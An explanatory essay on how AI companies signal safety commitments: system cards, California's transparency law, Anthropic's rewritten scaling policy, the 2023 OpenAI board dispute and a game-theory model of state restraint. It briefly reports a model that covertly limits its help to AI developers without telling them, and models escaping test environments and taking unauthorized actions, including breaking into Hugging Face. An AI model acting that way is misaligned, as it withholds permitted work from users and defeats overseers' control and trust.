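
After GPT-4, system cards became a normal part of releasing a large model. In 2023, companies also made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on how closely their public conduct matched those commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 percent, but the average was 54 percent.

In the spring of 2025 several companies fell behind on safety reporting. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, a shorter document similar to a system card. A Google spokesperson said on April 2 that more safety information was "forthcoming", but Google had still not published the card a week later. OpenAI had released its Deep Research tool weeks before publishing the tool's system card, and critics found Meta's report on Llama 4 short and lacking in detail. These lapses showed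 that a company could skip a report and keep selling its model, which made a prompt and detailed report more informative.

Since January 1, 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required developers of the most powerful models to publish a report with each new one, and the largest developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. If careful and careless companies both have to publish, publication no longer distinguishes them, just as Spence's employer would learn nothing from schooling if everyone had to attend. The law does make the reports more reliable, since it forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and allows fines of up to $1 million for a violation, though that is a small amount for companies of this size.

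Outsiders can still learn from what a company discloses beyond the legal minimum. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Fable 5 that the model would sometimes limit its help to AI developers without telling them. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. Fortune (2026) describes the backlash from critics, who thought a tool should either do what a user asks or tell the user that it won't. Most users would probably never have noticed the limits without the card, so the disclosure brought Anthropic criticism that it could have avoided by staying silent, although the critics objected to the policy and not to Anthropic's honesty about it.

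A long report is also hard to check. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the card's best test results, because the tests depended on Anthropic's internal tools or on very large computing budgets. Simula found similar practices across the industry, and found that Anthropic's card gave more information on some points than the OpenAI and Google cards it had reviewed.

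### Held-back models in 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* explains that Anthropic considered the model too good at hacking. Anthropic gave selected technology partners access through a program called Project Glasswing so they could strengthen their defenses before other developers built similar models.

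As a signal, this was almost the reverse of the 2022 delay, because everybody knew about Mythos and the system card described what it could do. But Anthropic probably gave up less by restricting Mythos than it had by staying silent about Claude. A warning that a model is dangerously capable also advertises it. TPI Media Group reported a mix of alarm and skepticism, and noted that awe of the technology could help Anthropic if it sold shares to the public. A Fudan University analysis similarly treats the company's safety message as a way to strengthen its market position. When Anthropic then released a model of this kind for general use, with guardrails, Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, accused the company of playing the media "like a fiddle" and recalled that in 2019 OpenAI had called GPT-2 too dangerous to release.

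The later release does not prove that the warning was insincere. If the danger came from unrestricted access, a careful company would add safeguards and then release the model. But a company looking for publicity would do the same, so observers cannot tell the two apart from this sequence of events.

Government pressure has made a company's restraint even harder to interpret. The Center for American Progress argues that the Trump administration implicitly threatened other developers by using export controls against Anthropic, and that the administration's review program for new models is voluntary in name only. A company that delays a release because it fears the government reveals little about how much it values safety.

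Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of danger in OpenAI's own safety framework. OpenAI also committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful actions. Altman said the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", meaning they sometimes acted against their developers' goals. A month earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that other models had escaped a test environment and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

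The two-week pause was short, but OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and admitted that its models had a serious fault. It also had reasons to pause that had little to do with restraint. Even a careless company might stop after a public break-in to avoid another one. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI would have lost more researchers without the pause, though he also considered it a legitimate effort.

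Toner, by then a former member of OpenAI's board, called the pause a positive sign. In her view, pacing means developers giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than a fixed delay. This is a better goal because some faults take longer to fix than others. However, it is harder to use as a signal, because outsiders cannot tell whether a company has taken enough time unless they know what its tests found.

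### Anthropic rewrites its promise

In the March 2023 post that explained Claude's delay, Anthropic said it planned to make "externally legible commitments" to develop models beyond a certain level of ability only if it could meet safety standards. Such a commitment would tie the company's hands, since anyone could compare its conduct with the text. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which included a promise to pause development if its models advanced faster than its ability to keep them safe.

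It can be hard to decide whether a company has broken a promise of this kind, as a dispute in 2025 showed. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its third level of protections as a precaution, and said it had not determined whether the model needed them. In a discussion of the post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, one commenter accepted that Anthropic had changed its original commitment but asked whether the company had technically broken it.

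The larger change came in February 2026 with version 3.0 of the policy. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical essay, points out that the promise to pause was gone. Anthropic replaced it with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", goals that the company publishes and grades itself on. The person who led the rewriting acknowledged that people had easily come to think Anthropic was committed to pausing on its own, and he held the company responsible for that. He defended the new policy as better for safety, partly because some old requirements had distorted the company's work.

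Critics objected, but Anthropic suffered little visible harm. Five months later, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave it the highest overall grade and ranked it first in five of six areas. By August the company was preparing to sell shares. The grades compare companies with one another, so Anthropic could come first by being better than weak competitors, and it may have lost employees or goodwill in ways that no index measures. Still, a promise ties a company's hands only if changing the promise would also hurt the company, and Anthropic was free to rewrite its commitment to pause instead of breaking it.

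Anthropic stopped some of its training that summer. On the Friday before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic had argued that its safeguards, if followed, made a pause unnecessary. But it too had found models gaining unauthorized access during tests, and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that it later disclosed a slowdown. Most of the training had resumed by September 1, while some high-risk parts were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring. Anthropic also agreed to work with METR, an organization that tests AI models, on an independent review, whereas in 2022 nobody outside the company could check why it was holding Claude back.

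## The OpenAI board dispute and later research

When "Decoding Intentions" appeared in October 2023, Toner had been on OpenAI's board for two years. On November 17, less than a month later, she and three other directors fired Altman. He returned within five days, after nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to quit, and Toner left the board. News reports soon linked the firing to the paper, because Altman had complained about it and tried to remove Toner from the board.

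### Altman's complaint

The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Sought to Oust OpenAI Board Member Before Firing* and Futurism describe an email, seen by the New York Times, in which Altman reprimanded Toner. He thought the paper criticized OpenAI's approach to safety while praising Anthropic's. He also said it put OpenAI at risk during an investigation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law. Futurism links the investigation to a leak of users' personal information. Fortune (2023) describes a broader inquiry into whether OpenAI broke the law by scraping public data and publishing false information through its chatbot. Toner defended the paper as an academic analysis.

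Altman had some grounds for complaint. A regulator may take a director's criticism more seriously than an outsider's, because a director knows the company from the inside and risks losing a board seat. A director's praise of a rival is more believable than an unconnected academic's for the same reasons. But the FTC could have learned little from this paper. Its points about copyright, data labelers and easily tricked models repeated what critics had already said in public. The reported email also describes a risk to OpenAI, not any damage the paper had done.

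Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, also disapproved. He testified under oath on October 1, 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he no longer remembered what the paper criticized, only that it praised Anthropic. He thought publishing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a board member. He discussed Toner's departure with Altman and supported it "at least at one point". His disapproval of the paper is more telling because he was no ally of Altman's and had considered removing him for at least a year. But when he testified, he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and believed the company was probably paying his lawyers.

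OpenAI's lawyer also asked in the deposition about Toner's connections to Anthropic. Sutskever recalled a proposal, made the weekend after the firing, for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He remembered Toner as the most supportive director but did not know which side had proposed it. The talks ended almost immediately. They took place weeks after the paper came out, so they are weak evidence about why it praised Anthropic.

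A director's duties also do not settle whether Helen Toner should have published the paper. David Schizer, a governance expert paid by Musk's side, testified at trial that directors of a nonprofit owe it care, loyalty and fidelity to its mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). OpenAI's stated mission is to benefit humanity, and a director could reasonably believe that honest research on AI safety served that mission. Toner could also have warned her colleagues before publishing.

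### The pretext theory

Others believe Altman used the paper as an excuse. Willison (2023) quotes the writer Gwern, who called the offending passage "an inoffensive page in a paper no one read". Gwern argued that removing Toner would have given Altman the majority he needed to appoint friendly directors. Of OpenAI's six directors at the time, Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman worked for the company, while Toner, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley did not. Without Toner, the three insiders could have outvoted the two remaining outsiders.

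The plan would have needed Sutskever's vote, and Altman apparently did not know that Sutskever wanted him removed. Sutskever testified that he kept his criticisms from Altman because he feared Altman would make the board's discussions "disappear". The vote count is therefore a possible motive for Altman, but nobody has produced a document in which he states it.

In an interview quoted by Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, Toner said that Altman then "started lying to other board members" to push her out. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* summarizes a New Yorker account in which directors felt that he had misrepresented their views on removing her. Altman's side admitted that he had been "ham-fisted" but denied that he had manipulated anyone. Both sides agree that he tried to remove Toner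 but disagree about whether he lied. The claim that he wanted control of the board remains an inference.

### Why the directors fired Altman

The paper was at most a minor reason for Altman's firing. Toner said in the same interview that when the quarrel over it began, the board was "already talking pretty seriously about whether we needed to fire him". She described his behavior afterward as another example of dishonesty. Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*, reports her earlier statement that the board fired Altman because it had lost trust in him, not because of AI safety or a wish to slow OpenAI down.

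Other accounts also date the trouble to before October 2023. Futurism's *Trial by Fire*, which summarizes a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, reports that a director learned by chance that summer of problems with OpenAI's Startup Fund, and that the board later discovered Altman owned the fund. Sutskever sent the outside directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". In her testimony, McCauley listed complaints from senior staff, lies and resistance to oversight. According to Fortune (2026), jurors saw video testimony in May 2026 in which Toner named Sutskever's concerns as a starting point for the decision.

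These witnesses had all voted to fire Altman, so they had reason to present the decision as principled. Some of their evidence was also secondhand. Sutskever got most of his from Mira Murati, a senior OpenAI executive, and did not check it with the other people involved. But the Startup Fund discovery and Sutskever's year of doubts came before the paper, which makes it hard to treat the paper as the cause of the firing.

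The dispute also showed how weakly OpenAI had bound itself to its promises. McCauley had believed the nonprofit was "structured to resist pressure from investors". Its board could fire a chief executive who neglected the mission, and that power gave outsiders a reason to trust the company's promises. When the directors fired Altman, the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft worked to bring him back, and most of those directors lost their seats. In 2024 Toner and McCauley wrote that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives".

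### Applying the ideas after 2023

While the boardroom story was still in the news, Daniels returned to the paper's ideas in a December 15, 2023, article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The article discussed President Biden's executive order on AI and stressed the importance of clear signals in AI policymaking, according to CSET's *Costly signaling* (2023). The order was a stronger signal than a speech because it directed federal agencies to act. But a president can revoke an executive order alone, so foreign governments could not rely on it as a lasting American commitment. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden issued it.

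Rosenstock's "Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics", published in May 2023, asks how easily a sender can fake a signal of good intentions, which is a different question from how much the signal costs. A rich but careless developer can afford an expensive gesture. An inspection may be hard to fake even when it is cheap, if the inspector chooses what to examine. The difference matters most when an insincere sender has more to gain from being believed than a sincere one, the situation Patell and Guest study.

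### A country about to dominate its rivals

*Demonstrating Restraint*, by Patell and Guest, cites "Decoding Intentions" and uses Quek's four types of cost. If the United States seemed likely to obtain AI that outperforms people at most mental work, rivals might fear that it would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that one state could impose its will on all others and keep that position. They might then start a war to prevent this. Patell and Guest doubt that such a lead is technically certain, but rivals could act on the fear alone. The paper asks how the United States could show that it would not use the lead to threaten other countries' survival.

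In their model, state A is developing the AI and state B is its rival. A is either restrained, with nothing to gain from dominating B, or aggressive. Only A knows which. The game has three steps:

1. A chooses a signal of size *m*, where zero means no signal.
2. B sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war. If it does, the game ends.
3. If B has waited, A obtains its decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it.

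The model uses letters for the payoffs, so these numbers are invented. War is worth −4 to each side. Domination is worth 10 to an aggressive A and −20 to B. If B waits and A does not exploit its lead, both get 0, apart from any cost of the signal. The table shows an aggressive A's payoffs after it sends a signal of size 12.

| Type of cost | B attacks | A exploits its lead | A holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
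| **Sunk costs** | −16 | −2 | −12 |
| **Installment costs** | −4 | −2 | −12 |
| **Tying hands** | −4 | −2 | 0 |
| **Reducible costs** | −16 | −2 | 0 |

Like the gifts to charity in the earlier example, sunk and installment costs do not change A's better choice, so they could work only by separating restrained states from aggressive ones. They fail to do this because a restrained A would accept a cost of at most 4 to avoid a war in which it would lose 4. An aggressive A would accept up to 14, because it would avoid the same war and also gain 10 from domination. Any sunk cost large enough to deter the aggressive state would also deter the restrained one.

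This reverses the earlier example, in which the careful company gained more from being believed than the careless one did. Patell and Guest argue that an aggressive state can copy the signal, wait for its advantage and then attack. Installment costs have the same flaw, even if A cannot stop incurring them.

Tying hands can change A's choice. If the penalty for exploiting its lead is 8, A still gains 2 by betraying B. If the penalty is 12, A loses 2, so even an aggressive A holds back. In the appendix's notation, the signal works only if the gain from domination, *V*<sub>D</sub>, is no greater than the penalty, *m*. Both kinds of state then accept the penalty, because B would attack if they refused. B never learns which kind it faces, but it doesn't need to, since neither will betray it.

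Tied hands can also expose an aggressive state under narrower conditions. Suppose an aggressive A fears that a rival will catch up if A doesn't use its lead, and counts this danger as a loss of at least 4. If the penalty for domination is at least 14, the aggressive A would rather fight now than make the promise. A restrained A would make the promise, so refusing would reveal that A is aggressive.

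A large enough penalty is hard to arrange. Patell and Guest doubt that voters would punish a broken promise to an adversary. They also point out that foreign governments enforce promises by withholding future cooperation, which a country with a decisive advantage may no longer need. Such a country might still regret being feared instead of admired, but Patell and Guest think this would not be enough by itself.

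### Putting assets in escrow

Patell and Guest see more promise in escrow, in which an independent party holds assets until both sides have met agreed conditions. The United States would deposit money or other property, which it would lose if it attacked. The deposit is a reducible cost, since the United States would recover it by not attacking. Escrow has to meet the same condition as tying hands, *V*<sub>D</sub> ≤ *m*, so in the example a deposit of 12 would work but one of 8 would not.

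The case for escrow therefore rests on who imposes the penalty, not on the equations. Voters and allies may forgive a broken promise or lose their influence over a dominant country, whereas a custodian already has the assets. The deposit also adds a risk for A. In the model, A loses it if B attacks anyway, which is why the first column shows −16 instead of −4. A real agreement would have to settle who gets the deposit after an attack, because a rival that stood to receive it would have another reason to start a war.

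One difficulty is that if the custodian returns the assets on a fixed day, an aggressive country can wait until the day after to attack. Patell and Guest suggest depositing something the owner can keep using, such as AI chips in a foreign jurisdiction that American companies operate remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips after an attack, so the deposit would never have to end. However, this proposal would conflict with years of American export controls. Alternatively, the custodian could hold the assets until long after the United States reached an agreed level of AI, which would give rivals time to negotiate or catch up.

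An aggressive country might also take the assets back by force. The custodian could destroy them at the first sign of an attack, so the aggressor would have to strike its rival and the custodian at the same time. That would be harder, but perhaps not very hard for a country with a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such an arrangement today, and they are not sure it should.

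### Changing power and changing leaders

The right size of deposit is hard to set because of what Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem. The signal has to influence a country after AI has made it much richer and stronger than it was when it sent the signal. A deposit worth 12 to the country today might be worth only 6 to it then, less than the 10 it would gain from domination. Patell and Guest suggest deposits that grow with the economy, or assets that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artifacts. The power shift also makes past restraint weaker evidence, since a country may have held back only because others could stop it.

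The type-shift problem, which already appeared in the history of the chip controls, arises when a restrained government becomes aggressive or an aggressive one replaces it. In the model, *p* is the chance that this happens to A before it obtains its advantage. If B expects a changed A to exploit its lead, B loses an average of 20 × *p* by waiting, compared with 4 by fighting now. B therefore waits only if *p* is 20 percent or less. In general, B waits only if *p* ≤ *c*/*V*<sub>B</sub>, where *c* is what B loses by going to war and *V*<sub>B</sub> is what it loses if A dominates it.

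Patell and Guest conclude that a change of type can undo even the tied-hands solution. This assumes, though their appendix does not say so, that the new government values domination more than the penalty or can cancel the penalty. A penalty of 12 would still stop a newly aggressive government that valued domination at 10, but not one that valued it at 15. Type shifts are therefore most damaging to signals that only reveal a government's present character.

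### Why uncertainty helps

All these results assume that A will certainly obtain a decisive advantage. Real rivals would be unsure whether such a lead is possible, whether the United States is about to get one, and whether it would use the lead against them. They might also expect to catch up later. Patell and Guest are more hopeful under these conditions, because the United States would only have to make war look worse than waiting, not remove every fear.

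With the invented numbers and no signal, if B is certain that A will obtain its advantage, B waits only if it sees at most a 20 percent chance that A is aggressive. If B sees only a 25 percent chance that A will obtain the advantage, it waits as long as the chance of aggression is at most 80 percent, since 0.25 × 0.8 × 20 is 4. Modest evidence that lowered B's estimate of aggression from 90 to 75 percent would then prevent a war, but it would not help if B were certain that A would obtain the advantage.

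Patell and Guest therefore suggest combining several weaker measures in the near term. The United States could use regular diplomacy to show rivals that its aims had not changed. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave. Congress could require presidents to consult it before a first strike, which would make breaking a promise more politically damaging. This requirement would need careful wording. One earlier bill defined a significant armed conflict partly by whether it involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and a fast attack by AI weapons might meet neither condition.

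Some of these signals could also backfire. If the Pentagon suddenly tightened its rules on AI weapons, rivals might conclude that it knew of a breakthrough they had not considered. An announcement meant to reassure them would then remove some of the doubt that had made them willing to wait. Patell and Guest raise this danger for changes to Directive 3000.09 and to the Pentagon's most secret weapons programs. For the secret programs, they expect the benefits of reassurance to outweigh the danger, because a rule change would be only weak evidence that a decisive advantage was near.
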